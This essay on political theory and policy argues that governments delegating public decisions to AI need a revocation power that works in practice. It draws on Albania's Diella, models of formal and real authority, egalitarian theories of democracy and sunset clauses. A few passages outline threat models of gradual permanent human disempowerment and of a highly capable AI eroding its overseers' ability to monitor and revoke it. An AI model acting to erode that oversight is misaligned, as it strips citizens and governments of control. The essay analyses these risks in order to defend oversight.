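# Keeping the Power to Take Back Decisions Delegated to AI

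## What it means to delegate public decisions to AI and to take them back

Governments have always delegated some decisions, giving another body authority to make them while keeping the right to withdraw that authority. Legislatures leave detailed rules to ministries, ministries leave inspections and payments to agencies, and cities hire private firms to run water or transport. Governments have begun to consider delegating decisions to AI systems too, in work such as judging bids for public contracts. Revoking a delegation means taking the authority back, so that the decisions return to people or pass to someone else.

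It is easy to write a right of revocation into a law or a contract, but nobody may be able to use it ten years later, because the officials who once did the work may have left and the records may exist only in the supplier's format. Philosophers who justify democracy by the equality of citizens have their own reasons to care about this, but the problem matters to anyone who wants the right to be usable in practice.

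### From advice to handing over for good

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of people who use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task. For public power, the definition also needs to include the right to take that authority back. According to the study, a user who gives a vague instruction also lets the agent decide much of how to do the task. For example, a ministry that asks a system to find the bid with the "best value" also lets it decide part of what "best value" means.

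One way to tell the levels apart is to ask what happens if no person acts. When AI only advises, nothing happens until an official makes a decision, which she could have made without the AI's output. Albania uses AI in roughly this way to translate its laws and align them with those of the European Union, as *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) describes, and parliament still has to pass the laws. The Albanian government also plans to have 83 AI assistants for members of parliament by the end of 2026. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, these will brief members on sessions they missed and suggest replies in debate.

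With human sign-off, the system produces a decision that takes effect once a person approves it. Albania's planned procurement system, described below, is at this level. A person "in the loop" might approve a plan, confirm a payment, watch the system run or inspect the finished product, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that each position comes with different information. For example, someone who approves a plan cannot catch a mistake in one of its details. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports a related worry about Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which deals with human oversight. In the legal scholar Fink's analysis, the overseer risks becoming a "liability sponge" who absorbs the blame for failures she could not realistically have prevented.

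In delegation proper, a decision takes effect without a person approving it, and people keep the right to end the arrangement. Since 2017, Germany's tax code has allowed tax offices to issue assessments by machine alone, unless something in the case gives an official reason to look at it. This is a modest example because the software mostly applies fixed rules, but it has the legal structure of delegation, since no official approves these individual assessments and the legislature can repeal the provision.

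A veto arrangement falls between sign-off and full delegation. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar range of arrangements for transferring power from a company or government to democratic processes such as citizens' assemblies. At one level, the process makes a decision that takes effect unless the authority vetoes it under a procedure fixed in advance. At the next level, the decision is binding. The paper also notes that binding power can have a time limit, such as two years. An AI system's authority can likewise be temporary, even if nobody can overrule its individual decisions.

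Handing power over for good means that nobody can take it back. There is no clear present-day case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the most extreme form, permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. Delegation alone does not amount to this, the paper notes, since people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the AI, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. In the sequence it outlines, authority moves to AI, human agency erodes, and then the means of restoring that agency disappear, without anyone formally giving up power at any point. A polity could therefore become permanently disempowered while its laws still described the delegation as revocable.

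### Albania's AI minister

The best-known attempt to give an AI system public office, Albania's Diella, shows that a system's title may not match how much authority has been delegated to it. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's online portal. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a cabinet minister and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The government then played parliament a video of the avatar, with a script that described its role as "not here to replace people, but to help them", according to Fortune (2025).

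The legal change was much smaller than the announcement suggested. The president's list of ministers did not include Diella. Instead, a decree made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". A month later, DW found no evidence that the system had a real decision-making role.

Little had changed by late 2026. *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026) reported in August that Diella would "eventually" help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, and that the government had not yet fully explained how. By then, prosecutors were investigating senior officials of the agency that built Diella, whom they accuse of rigging other tenders. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, gave autumn of the following year as her target for bringing AI into procurement, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet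 publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, a press notice from the government's Media and Information Agency.

Rama has since said that work on the new electronic procurement system is about to start, and that AI will support every step but people will still make the decisions. In his speech, in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he says these steps include drafting the technical specifications, calculating the price ceiling, and examining and scoring the bids, using a virtual file on each business that draws on more than 40 public registers. Rama had promised something like delegation, but his government now plans to have people sign off on the AI's work, and Albanians can so far use only a chatbot.

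Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament tried to undo the appointment by asking the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant provisions. The court refused on 8 October 2026, leaving the decrees in force, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). But it held that the use of AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. That seems to rule out permanently handing over power under Albanian law, and it may rule out delegation proper as well.

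The court's full reasons followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the majority described Diella as a program for processing procurement data, not an office-holder or a ministry, so the rules on who may become a minister did not apply to it. The article also reports that two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down. The majority in effect agreed with critics who had argued that an algorithm cannot be a minister, and this was part of the reason it found nothing to review.

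### Who can revoke, and what they can revoke

Rama, who answers for Diella's functioning, could presumably switch it off at any time. The 39 members could not get a court to do so. They had also tried to frame the case as a dispute between branches of the state, but the court found that they lacked standing because they were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by it. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints the text. A parliamentary majority could pass a law to remove Diella. Voters could remove Rama, though only at an election that would also depend on many other issues.

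Most democracies divide this power in some way among voters, the legislature, the responsible ministry and the courts. The ministry usually manages the contract and can change the supplier, but if a statute requires automated processing, only the legislature can drop the requirement. A court can stop an unlawful use, but only after someone with standing brings a case, and it cannot procure a better system. Voters can dismiss the people in charge but may have no say over what the next government does with the software.

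What a government revokes also varies. It can dismiss one supplier, retire one model (the trained system that produces the outputs), or stop using AI for the task. Suppose an office uses AI to decide housing benefit claims. If it switches to a competitor that licenses the same model, the same claimants get the same wrong answers. If it keeps its supplier but requires a different model, the errors change but the office still depends on that company. Neither change brings the office closer to deciding claims with its own staff.

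A government may also be able to replace its AI supplier without being able to return the work to people. Having five suppliers in the market makes any one of them easy to replace, but it does not help a government that wants people to do the work again. When a minister defends a system by saying that the government can always cancel the contract, that may be true, but it does not establish whether the government could manage without AI.

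### Formal power and effective power

Formal power is what the law or a contract entitles someone to do, while effective power is what they could actually do if they chose to, with consequences they could bear. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) made a closely related distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions. They explained the separation between the two in terms of information.

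The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent who works for her. They face several possible projects that look identical at the outset, some of them very bad. Each can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The principal learns everything with probability E and otherwise learns nothing; for the agent the probability is e. An informed principal picks her favourite project, worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, he proposes *his* favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their aims agree. She may refuse. But refusal yields her nothing, and a blind choice could be a disaster, so she approves. Her expected payoff is

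U = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost to her of becoming informed. The middle term covers the cases in which the agent has real authority. The principal could overrule him in every one of them, and she never does.

Suppose, for illustration, that an official looks properly into one case in five (E = 0.2) and an AI system has a recommendation ready in 95% of cases (e = 0.95). The recommendation then determines the outcome in 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of cases. If her caseload grows until she can look into only one case in twenty, that share rises to about 90% without any change in the law.

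α affects how well the principal does, but not whether she approves. An uninformed official is better off approving whether α is 0.9 or 0.3. In the model, then, a high approval rate is not evidence that the recommendations are good, because it may only mean that the person approving them has no time to examine them.

Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority towards the agent even when the principal gives up no rights. These include overload, urgency, and oversight split among several superiors, especially when all of them must agree before they intervene. Most of these conditions are common in ministries. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the argument to AI systems, which can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even when managers keep the formal sign-off. Albania's procurement plan raises this concern, because an official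 who signs the award after software has helped to draft the specifications, set the price ceiling and score the bids may have very little left to decide.

Ideas about delegating to human agents carry over imperfectly to AI. In the 1997 paper, "delegation" means a transfer that the principal *cannot* overrule, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning here. One argument for such a transfer is that an agent who need not fear being overruled works harder to find things out. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) keeps the terms "principal" and "agent" but replaces the agent's rival interests with misalignment and drift, meaning dispositions that depart from the principal's aims from the start or over time. If that is right, the argument for giving up the right to overrule is much weaker, because software has no obvious reason to do less work when someone might reject its output.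 The argument still applies to the company that sells the software, which may well invest more if the government cannot dismiss it.

Overruling one decision is also different from ending a whole arrangement. In the model, a principal who refuses a proposal gets zero, but a ministry that switches off the system that pays benefits without a replacement ends up well below zero. Effective power therefore requires more than information.

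### The five links of a revocation

A revocation that works needs all of the following, in this order. The examples are imaginary.

1. **Someone notices the failure.** An AI system that scores bids starts to mark down new firms, and since losing bidders see only their own score, nobody spots the pattern.
2. **A body decides to act.** The audit office publishes the pattern, and the ministry and the parliamentary committee each wait for the other to respond.
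3. **A replacement exists.** The ministry resolves to have people score the bids again and discovers that the last official who had done it retired four years ago.
4. **The cost is bearable.** A second supplier could take over, but the move would mean converting ten years of records and paying for two systems at once, and the finance ministry refuses.
5. **The withdrawal takes effect.** The minister signs the order, and regional offices go on using the scores because their award form still has a box for them.

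One broken link is enough to stop the revocation, so moderate weakness in every link can do as much damage as one serious fault. If each of the five links independently had an 80% chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time. The links are not really independent, which is a reason for a government to score each one in its exit plan and then check which of them rely on the same people. The officials who could take a task back are often best placed to notice that it is going wrong, so a ministry that lays them off to save money weakens both the first link and the third.

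## Why equal control over AI decision-makers requires a revocation power that works

A government that cannot take back a delegated task is at risk if the work goes badly. Some philosophers of democracy would object even if the work went well, because citizens who cannot remove a decision-maker may no longer control their government as equals. The strength of this objection depends on what equal control consists of, and Niko Kolodny and Philip Pettit have given two influential accounts of it.

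### Equality as a reason for democracy

Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, defends democracy on the ground that people who live under political rule should be able to relate to one another as social equals. He sets aside several familiar defences, such as that democracy gives people what they want or lets them govern themselves. His book *The Pecking Order* (2023) turns his defence into what he calls a claim against inferiority, the complaint a person has when others stand above her in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, explains that the state gives rise to this complaint because its power is vastly superior, final and inescapable, yet is held by other people.

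Kolodny's main answer to the complaint is a condition he calls Equal Influence. Anyone subject to such power must have as much opportunity as anyone else for informed, autonomous influence over how officials use it. But ministers and legislators have far more influence than voters. Kolodny replied in 2014 that officials are agents and citizens are their principals. *Representative Democracy and Social Equality* (Ingham 2021) gives the example of a client, who does not become the social inferior of the attorney she hires.

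The 2023 book adds two principles. According to Supersession, if one party controls how a second party uses its power over you, you are subordinate to the first party and not to the second. According to Downward Equalization, if you have an equal say within the controlling body, that equality makes up for inequality lower down. For example, a tax inspector has power over a taxpayer, but a minister controls the inspector, the electorate controls the minister, and the taxpayer has the same vote as the inspector. That equal vote makes up for the inspector's power only if the electorate can control the minister and the minister can control the inspector. If an AI system replaces the inspector, the minister has to be able to control the system.

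Bistagnino (2025), in *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence*, describes Kolodny's distinction between three ways citizens can control officials. Directive control is deciding what officials do, occupancy control is choosing and removing them, and regulative control is setting legal limits on them. A power to revoke an AI system's authority is a form of occupancy control, and Kolodny thinks occupancy control is not enough by itself.

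Pettit starts from freedom instead of equality. He defines freedom as non-domination, or not being subject to a power that can interfere in one's life without one's control, even if it never does. In *On the People's Terms* (2012) he argues that a state avoids dominating its citizens only if their control over it meets three conditions. The control must be individualised, so that each citizen shares in it equally. It must be unconditioned, so that it does not depend on the goodwill of the government or anyone else. And it must be efficacious, so that a citizen who dislikes a decision can put it down to tough luck and not to someone else's will imposed on her. A right to end an AI contract would fail the second condition if it worked only while the supplier chose to cooperate.

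The two philosophers disagree about what is basic. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, argues that worries about domination conflate protection from invasion with objections to hierarchy. The disagreement matters for an AI that no one controls, but both accounts lead to similar requirements for most delegations.

### The argument in steps

Put together, these ideas support an argument that equal control requires effective revocability:

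1. Citizens are political equals only if each has as much opportunity as any other to influence final political decisions, and only if that opportunity is greater than zero.
2. When citizens delegate decisions, they remain political equals only if they keep control of whether the delegation continues.
3. They keep control of that only if a choice to end the delegation would in fact end it, at a cost they could bear.
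4. Letting an AI system make public decisions is a delegation.
5. So citizens who let AI make public decisions remain political equals only if they can effectively revoke its authority.

The words "greater than zero" matter because people can be equal in having no influence at all. Flanagan discusses a parallel problem in *A Dilemma for Proceduralist Theories of Democracy* (2024). If equal opportunity were all that mattered, a legislature could set tax policy by tossing a coin and no citizen could complain of inequality. Jeremy Waldron and Thomas Christiano avoid this result by requiring equal *positive* influence. If no one could influence an AI decision-maker, people would have equal influence over it only in the sense that they have equal influence over a coin toss.

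Not everyone accepts that political inequality makes people social unequals. *Democracy and Social Equality* uses a series of cases to argue that the link is at best contingent. Sharp is more sympathetic, but he points out that Kolodny never says which of our interests a claim against inferiority protects. Readers who reject the first premise for these reasons would need another argument for the conclusion.

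The second premise has a precedent in the work of the political scientist Robert Dahl. As Flanagan reads Dahl's earlier work, citizens either decide a matter by voting or delegate it to another authority while keeping the right to take it back. Kolodny's *Rule Over None I* initially defines a democratic decision in a similar way, as one where everyone subject to the decision has an equal opportunity for informed influence over it or over the decisions that delegate it.

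If people used their equal say to give up the right to take decisions back from AI, they would deny later citizens a comparable say. Some might want to give it up. In a 2021 IE University survey cited in Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician*, 51% of Europeans and more than 75% of Chinese respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Suppose a country votes by 60% to 40% to hand its tax policy to an AI forever. Everyone has an equal say on the day, but twenty years later the result binds people who were children at the time and have no say comparable to their parents'. Dahl warned that "what begins as delegation might end as alienation". Kolodny's position also rules out a permanent handover, since on Sharp's reading equal influence must be an ongoing feature of people's relationship to political power.

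The argument depends mostly on the third premise, because someone could accept the first two and still think that a clause in a statute is enough to keep citizens in control. Suppose, though, that 70% of voters back a party that promises to return benefit decisions to people. The party wins and repeals the law, but two years later the same software is still deciding the same claims because nobody else can. The voters had equal votes, but their votes had no effect on who decides benefit claims.

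When voters lose the ability to remove AI decision-making software, they also lose control over the people who can change what it decides. A defender of formal rights might reply that voters cannot abolish hurricanes either, and nobody considers that a failure of democracy. The comparison fails because people wrote the software and still maintain it.

### An AI is not a person, so can it be anyone's superior?

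Lechterman raises the most direct challenge to applying the social-equality defence of democracy to AI. He imagines an "algocrat", an AI that governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. Unlike a dictator, it would not live among its subjects or expect privileges from them. He concludes that the defence may not rule out such an AI. Kolodny's own theory also supports this conclusion, because he holds that only natural individuals can be one another's superiors or inferiors.

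The usual reply is to ask who controls the AI. By Supersession, a person whose bid or benefit claim an AI decides is subordinate to whoever controls the AI, which might be the company that trains it or the minister who sets its targets. This is a practical worry because officials of the agency behind Albania's Diella have been accused of rigging tenders. If such officials could adjust how an AI scored bids, they would have power over every bidder, however impersonal the software looked.

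People who can change an AI's decisions can outrank a citizen without interfering with her. Kolodny distinguishes power *over* someone from greater power *in comparison with* someone. A person has greater power in comparison with you if she has more power over other people in a group than you do. An engineer who can alter how an AI allocates school places has more power in this sense than other citizens, including those without children.

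This reply does not cover an AI that nobody controls. If everyone is equally powerless over a social arrangement, Kolodny sees grounds for complaint only if the arrangement itself gives some people more power, authority or regard than others. An algocrat that treated everyone alike might not do that. Pettit's account may handle this case better, if an AI counts as an agent with a will of its own. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) applies the account this way, arguing that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate citizens who could not effectively contest its decisions.

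Lechterman considers a different answer, that people ruled by an AI would be alienated from a social world they had not made. He is unsure how much this matters, since many people might accept some alienation in exchange for much less injustice. The equality argument is therefore strongest against the kind of AI that governments can buy today, which companies build and officials configure. It is much weaker against a fully autonomous ruler, and a defender of democracy who wants to exclude one probably needs the "greater than zero" clause or Pettit's account of freedom.

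### Does a power count if nobody uses it?

Governments may go decades without revoking a delegation that works well, so it may seem that the right to revoke serves no purpose and that citizens lose nothing if it decays.

Pettit's best-known example is a slave with a kindly master. The master never interferes, but he could, and so the slave is unfree. If an unused capacity to interfere is enough to make the master dominant, an unused capacity to revoke the AI's authority should be enough to keep a people in control, without their having to switch the system off every few years to prove it.

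But in both cases the capacity has to be real. A master who can no longer interfere doesn't dominate anyone, and in the same way, voters who can no longer end a delegation don't control it. If the AI keeps making good decisions after that, their position is closer to that of the slave with the kindly master. The results could be just as good, and the power just as unused, if the voters could end the delegation and had chosen to keep it, so one has to investigate whether they could end it.

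Kolodny would require more than an unused power to revoke. He thinks representatives must try to carry out something that counts as the people's will. An AI that ignored what the public wanted would not meet this requirement, even if the public could remove it.

### Rousseau's complaint about elections

Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* (1762) that the English are free only while they elect members of parliament and are slaves again once the election is over. His reason was that the general will "cannot be represented" (quoted in Bistagnino). Egalitarians still take the problem seriously. *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* (2018) argues that officials' wide discretion between elections makes representative democracy inherently problematic on grounds of equality. *Democratic Equality and the Elected Avatars of the People* compares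 representatives to a regent or guardian who acts in place of the ruling people.

In Ingham's sharper version of the complaint, a slave's owner dies and leaves a will that lets the slave choose his next owner from a list of candidates. The slave has a choice, but he is still a slave, because one of the candidates will own him whatever he does. Some AI procurement is uncomfortably similar, since a government that can change suppliers every five years but cannot do without AI is also only choosing from a list.

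Ingham's own solution is that social equality requires equal *arbitrary* power, meaning power to influence decisions according to one's personal preferences. Officials may have more power than citizens if rules and accountability prevent them from using it as they please. Some automated systems do well by this standard. Germany's rule-based tax software, for example, probably gives nobody much arbitrary power. But a system that scores bids by criteria only its supplier understands could give the supplier a great deal of it.

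Kolodny argues that choosing rulers is only part of democratic control. Representatives must also pursue the aims that voters could have predicted at the election, or perhaps those that voters will endorse at the next one. They may try to persuade the public, but if they fail, they may not go ahead anyway and call the result democratic. Bistagnino objects that this has representatives merely carry out instructions, when representation should be a dialogue in which both sides change their minds. Kolodny replies that a real dialogue with millions of citizens is impossible. An AI system might be able to hold millions of conversations, but this would meet Bistagnino's objection only if what people told it could change its decisions.

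Kolodny allows one exception, which may matter more for AI than for politicians. If voters really chose a representative for her independent judgement, whatever policies she favoured, then her following that judgement might count as doing the people's will. He considers this highly unrealistic because voters care about policies. It is easier to imagine a public adopting an AI system precisely because it trusts the system's judgement. The AI's decisions could then count as the people's will while that trust lasted. Once the trust was gone, it would be hard to maintain that they still did unless people could withdraw the AI's authority.

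Rousseau was less hostile to delegation than his remark about the English suggests. He thought the people could not be represented in making laws, but could and should be in carrying them out. He also wanted regular assemblies to open with two votes, one on whether to keep the present form of government and one on whether to leave it in the hands of those now in charge. His view would rule out an AI legislature, even one that was easy to dismiss, but would allow AI in administration as long as citizens regularly had a real chance to vote it out. A general election gives them only a weak version of that chance, because they are also voting on issues such as taxes and hospitals.

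### What if only some citizens can use the power?

A revocation power can work and still belong to the wrong people. In Albania, the prime minister can probably end Diella's role, but the opposition could not. Ministers always have some powers that citizens lack, but a minister who can end or keep a delegation for his own reasons has the kind of arbitrary power that Ingham objects to.

Unequal resources cause a similar problem even when formal rights are equal. A large company can pay analysts to find out that an AI tax system overcharges firms like itself, and then pay lobbyists to have the system withdrawn. A pensioner whom the system overcharges may never find out. Kolodny's theory allows a range of voting procedures but sets strict requirements for the conditions around them. He favours substantive limits on inequality of wealth because rich people can convert wealth into political influence.

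Abolishing a revocation power because only some people can use it would not make everyone equal, as a strict egalitarian might hope. The people who run the AI would keep whatever influence they have over its decisions and would no longer need to fear losing it. It makes more sense to give more citizens access to the power, for example through standing to sue or public funding for groups that represent claimants.

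Inequality also affects whether AI should help citizens decide whether to revoke. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) review experiments in which large language models (systems that analyse and generate text) summarise public opinion, combine people's views, represent individuals by predicting their preferences, or moderate discussions. In one project, Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 write policy statements designed to win wide support, and 84% of participants said their assigned statement captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally".

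Despite results like this, Lazar and Manuali want to keep language models out of formal democratic decisions. They argue that where power is already unequal and people disagree deeply, these models should not replace fair and transparent procedures. They are more hopeful about using them in informal public debate. Even someone who doubts that the rule should cover every formal decision can accept it for revocation. If a ministry used an AI system to predict whether voters wanted to keep that same system, the people who controlled the AI would have extra influence over the one decision meant to keep them in check.

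### Do defenders of democracy by results need revocability?

Instrumentalists defend democracy because it tends to produce better results than the alternatives, so they have no objection in principle to an unaccountable AI ruler. Lechterman argues that a consistent instrumentalist would have to consider people morally obligated to delegate to an AI ruler once it reliably governed better than they did and problems such as bias and hacking had been solved.

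Until then, an instrumentalist has good reason to want revocability as a way of correcting errors. Suppose an AI system turns out well with probability p. If it turns out badly, it does harm L when nobody can remove it, and a smaller harm c when people can, where c includes both the damage done before they act and the cost of leaving. The expected value of being able to revoke is then

V = (1 − p)(L − c)

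With p = 0.95, L = 100 and c = 20, V is 4. If the burden of keeping the power usable is 1, the power is well worth having. If confidence in the system rises to p = 0.999, V falls to 0.08, and the same instrumentalist should stop maintaining it.

For an egalitarian, by contrast, the case for revocability does not weaken as p rises. The egalitarian and the instrumentalist can therefore agree on policy while AI systems are unreliable but disagree later, when the systems have a good record and a finance ministry asks why it is still paying for an alternative. The instrumentalist also has to worry about whether the estimate of p is right, since people may become confident in a system for bad reasons, and a mistaken estimate of 0.999 would lead them to give up the means of correcting the mistake.

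Some other theories reach the egalitarian's conclusion for different reasons. In fiduciary theory, as Rost describes it, a government's authority comes from its obligation to act in the people's interest. On this view, people do not have to choose who governs them, but the arrangement must remain revocable.

### Necessary but not sufficient

A revocation power that works is not enough for equal control. An elected monarch could decide everything alone even if the people could dismiss her at any election. Flanagan argues that theories based only on political equality have trouble explaining what is undemocratic about her. A theory that requires officials to follow the majority's view on each issue also counts legislators who sometimes vote their conscience as undemocratic, while one that requires only that citizens choose the procedure counts the monarch as democratic. In 2014 Kolodny accepted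 that a legislature with a single member need not involve social inequality.

His later work gives more grounds for objecting to such a ruler. It requires an office to serve impersonal reasons, such as the public interest, at least as well as any alternative would, and it allows the holder no more discretion than those reasons justify. One official who makes every decision is unlikely to meet these conditions, and so is an AI system with authority over all of government, even if a simple majority could remove it overnight.

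It is harder to show that revocability is *necessary* for equal control. Suppose a city cannot do without its AI traffic system, but the council can change every rule the system follows. The citizens have directive control, and it seems strange to say that they are no longer political equals because the city cannot go back to human controllers. This objection may well be right for a narrow task with clear rules. But directive control works only while the system and its supplier follow instructions. If either stops, the council needs to be able to remove it, and a supplier that knows it cannot be removed has less reason to comply. Effective revocability is therefore necessary in practice for delegations that involve real discretion, because the other kinds of control depend on it. This conclusion assumes that citizens have a claim to equal control.

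Very capable AI could also undermine the power to revoke. According to Rost, delegation to bodies such as central banks works because legislatures can monitor them, assess them and revoke their authority. If an AI understood its overseers far better than they understood it, all three abilities would weaken together, since they depend on the same capacity for oversight. He proposes that using an override should never require capabilities that the overriding body lacks. An off-switch that a parliament could operate only on the AI's advice would fail this test, even if using it had no downsides.

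### How costly can exit become?

The third premise refers to a burden that citizens "could bear" but doesn't specify how large it can be. On one view, citizens are in control until the burden of leaving reaches some threshold. On the other, control is a matter of degree and weakens with every increase in that burden.

Kolodny's theory has elements of both. Escapability, which comes in degrees, is one of the factors that make an inequality of power less objectionable. He describes it as being able to escape the inequality "at will, with little cost or difficulty". He combines this with two thresholds. Power over people that reaches the lower threshold must serve impersonal reasons and involve no more discretion than those reasons justify. He puts the power of flight attendants and professors at this level. Power past the higher threshold must also be subject to equal influence, and he thinks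 that at least the upper reaches of the state are in this category.

Escapability in his sense concerns individuals, whereas revocation is an act of the whole polity, so one can exist without the other. A taxpayer cannot opt out of an AI that assesses her taxes unless she emigrates, even if parliament could replace it within a month. If anything, this makes the collective power more important, because people who cannot leave individually have no other way out.

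Citizens' collective control over an AI system weakens gradually as the cost of leaving it rises. As a rough calculation, suppose leaving costs C once and voters look ahead T years. Leaving is worth the money only if the system is worse than the alternative by more than C/T a year. If leaving costs €600 million and voters look ahead ten years, the system, or whoever controls it, can fall short by up to €60 million a year without giving voters a financial reason to leave. Doubling the exit cost doubles this margin. No single increase ends the citizens' control, but each one gives the people who run the system more room to serve their own ends.

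If leaving an AI system would stop pension payments for six months, perhaps no government could do it, however bad the system became. It then seems right to say that citizens have lost control altogether, not just some of it. A reasonable test is whether there is any realistic level of failure at which they could still leave. A polity that passes this test has some control, though perhaps much less than it should.

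The costs of replacing a system can also fall unequally. If a benefits system fails during a changeover, people who live on benefits go without money while better-off voters hardly notice. Claimants may vote to keep a system that treats them badly because they cannot afford to miss payments. Even if the average cost per citizen were small, claimants would not have equal power to replace the system unless the government had set aside money to keep paying them during the changeover.

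## Time limits on a delegation and periodic renewal

Even when citizens could manage without a delegation, they may never end it, because someone has to call a vote and win it. A sunset clause ends a law or authority on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which shifts that work to the people who want the delegation to continue.

### How a sunset clause reverses the default

Suppose a parliament with two chambers lets an AI system decide housing benefit claims, and five years later a majority in the lower chamber wants people to decide them again. If the delegation is permanent, that majority must get a repeal through both chambers and perhaps past a president's veto, and the AI system's supporters can block the repeal at any one of those points. If the delegation has an expiry date, the supporters must get a renewal through the same steps, and the lower-chamber majority can end the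 delegation by voting against it.

Elbridge Gerry argued in the first US Congress that a law on import duties should expire, because without a time limit the president or a single chamber could block its repeal. Gersen (2007) recounts the debate in *Temporary Legislation* and argues that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. That difference matters a great deal because legislation is so hard to pass.

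Alexander Hamilton defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding on similar grounds. He argued that legislators would have to vote again in front of their constituents, and that the opposition would have a regular chance to raise the alarm. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years, because no generation has the right to bind the next. James Madison replied that nobody can say where one generation ends, and that factions would fight over each approaching deadline.

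A time limit also changes what a supplier stands to gain. In Gersen's simplest case, a law that brings someone a benefit v every year forever is worth v/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight that person gives to next year's benefits relative to this year's. With δ = 0.9, a permanent delegation is worth 10v to its supplier. A three-year delegation with no chance of renewal is worth v(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 2.71v, so the supplier has much less reason to lobby for it. But if the supplier expects each renewal to succeed with probability r, the value rises to

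2.71v / (1 − 0.729r)

At r = 0.9, this is about 7.9v, so a supplier confident of renewal has nearly as much at stake as one with a permanent delegation.

### Expiry, review, reauthorisation and funding

With a hard expiry, the authority ends on a set date unless the legislature passes a new law. A review clause only requires someone to report by a certain date. The authority continues whatever the report concludes, so a government that dislikes the findings can ignore them.

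Under reauthorisation, the legislature grants authority or funding for a term and expects to pass a new law, often with changes, when the term ends. If it doesn't pass one, whether anything stops depends on what has expired. If funding has expired, the money stops. About a third of the US federal budget needs a new vote every year, which Gersen considers functionally similar to temporary legislation. Ending funding may be a weak limit on AI, though, because a ministry that has already paid for a system could keep using it at little extra cost.

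### Texas since 1977

About half of US states adopted sunset laws for their agencies after 1976. Most soon lost interest because the reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little. Texas kept going, and most of its agencies cease to exist on a date set in law unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them, usually for twelve years.

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) sets out the procedure. An agency first evaluates itself, and then the commission's staff publish their own assessment. The commission of ten legislators and two members of the public holds a hearing and votes on what to recommend. Reviewers must ask whether the agency uses AI, how the agency oversees it, and how it affects the agency's ability to do its job.

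According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, Texas has carried out 603 reviews since 1977. About 7% led to outright abolition (42 agencies and programmes) and 9% to a merger or transfer (54). The low abolition rate could mean that the reviews are a formality, or that most agencies deserve to continue. The commission reports that 80% of its recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law, which suggests that the deadline has been more useful for changing agencies than for ending them. It puts the savings since 1985 at $1.1 billion, though it has an interest in a high estimate.

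In 2025 the Texas legislature let the state's Lottery Commission expire by passing neither of the bills that would have continued it. Reviewers had found that the commission was often passive in critical functions. The state could keep selling lottery tickets because a separate law moved the lottery to the state's licensing department and gave it a new expiry date in 2029. Texas also allows an abolished agency up to a year to wind down.

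### Programmes that outlive their authorisation

The US Congress often funds programmes after their authorisations of appropriations have expired. These authorisations guide the spending committees on how much a programme should receive, often for a fixed number of years. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) found 1,447 that had expired before the 2026 budget year began, and linked 512 of them to a total of $494 billion in funding for 2026.

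There were 1,264 lapsed authorisations in 2024, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), up from 1,118 in 2022. The news site ExecutiveGov reported that about 44% of the 2022 group had expired more than ten years earlier.

These dates have little force because a programme's legal basis is often a separate law that stays in place. House and Senate rules can block money for a programme without a current authorisation, but legislators have often waived those rules. In 2025, Congress's budget office could not work out how much money 869 of the lapsed programmes received, according to RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026). A time limit on an AI delegation should therefore apply to the system's legal authority to make decisions, not only to its budget.

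### Surveillance powers that did lapse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act and set about half of its new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress briefly extended that deadline, then renewed most of the powers in March 2006. One of these was section 215, which let the FBI obtain business records with an order from a secret court. The government also used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, as Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. When section 215 came up for renewal in 2015, Congress continued it but ended the bulk collection.

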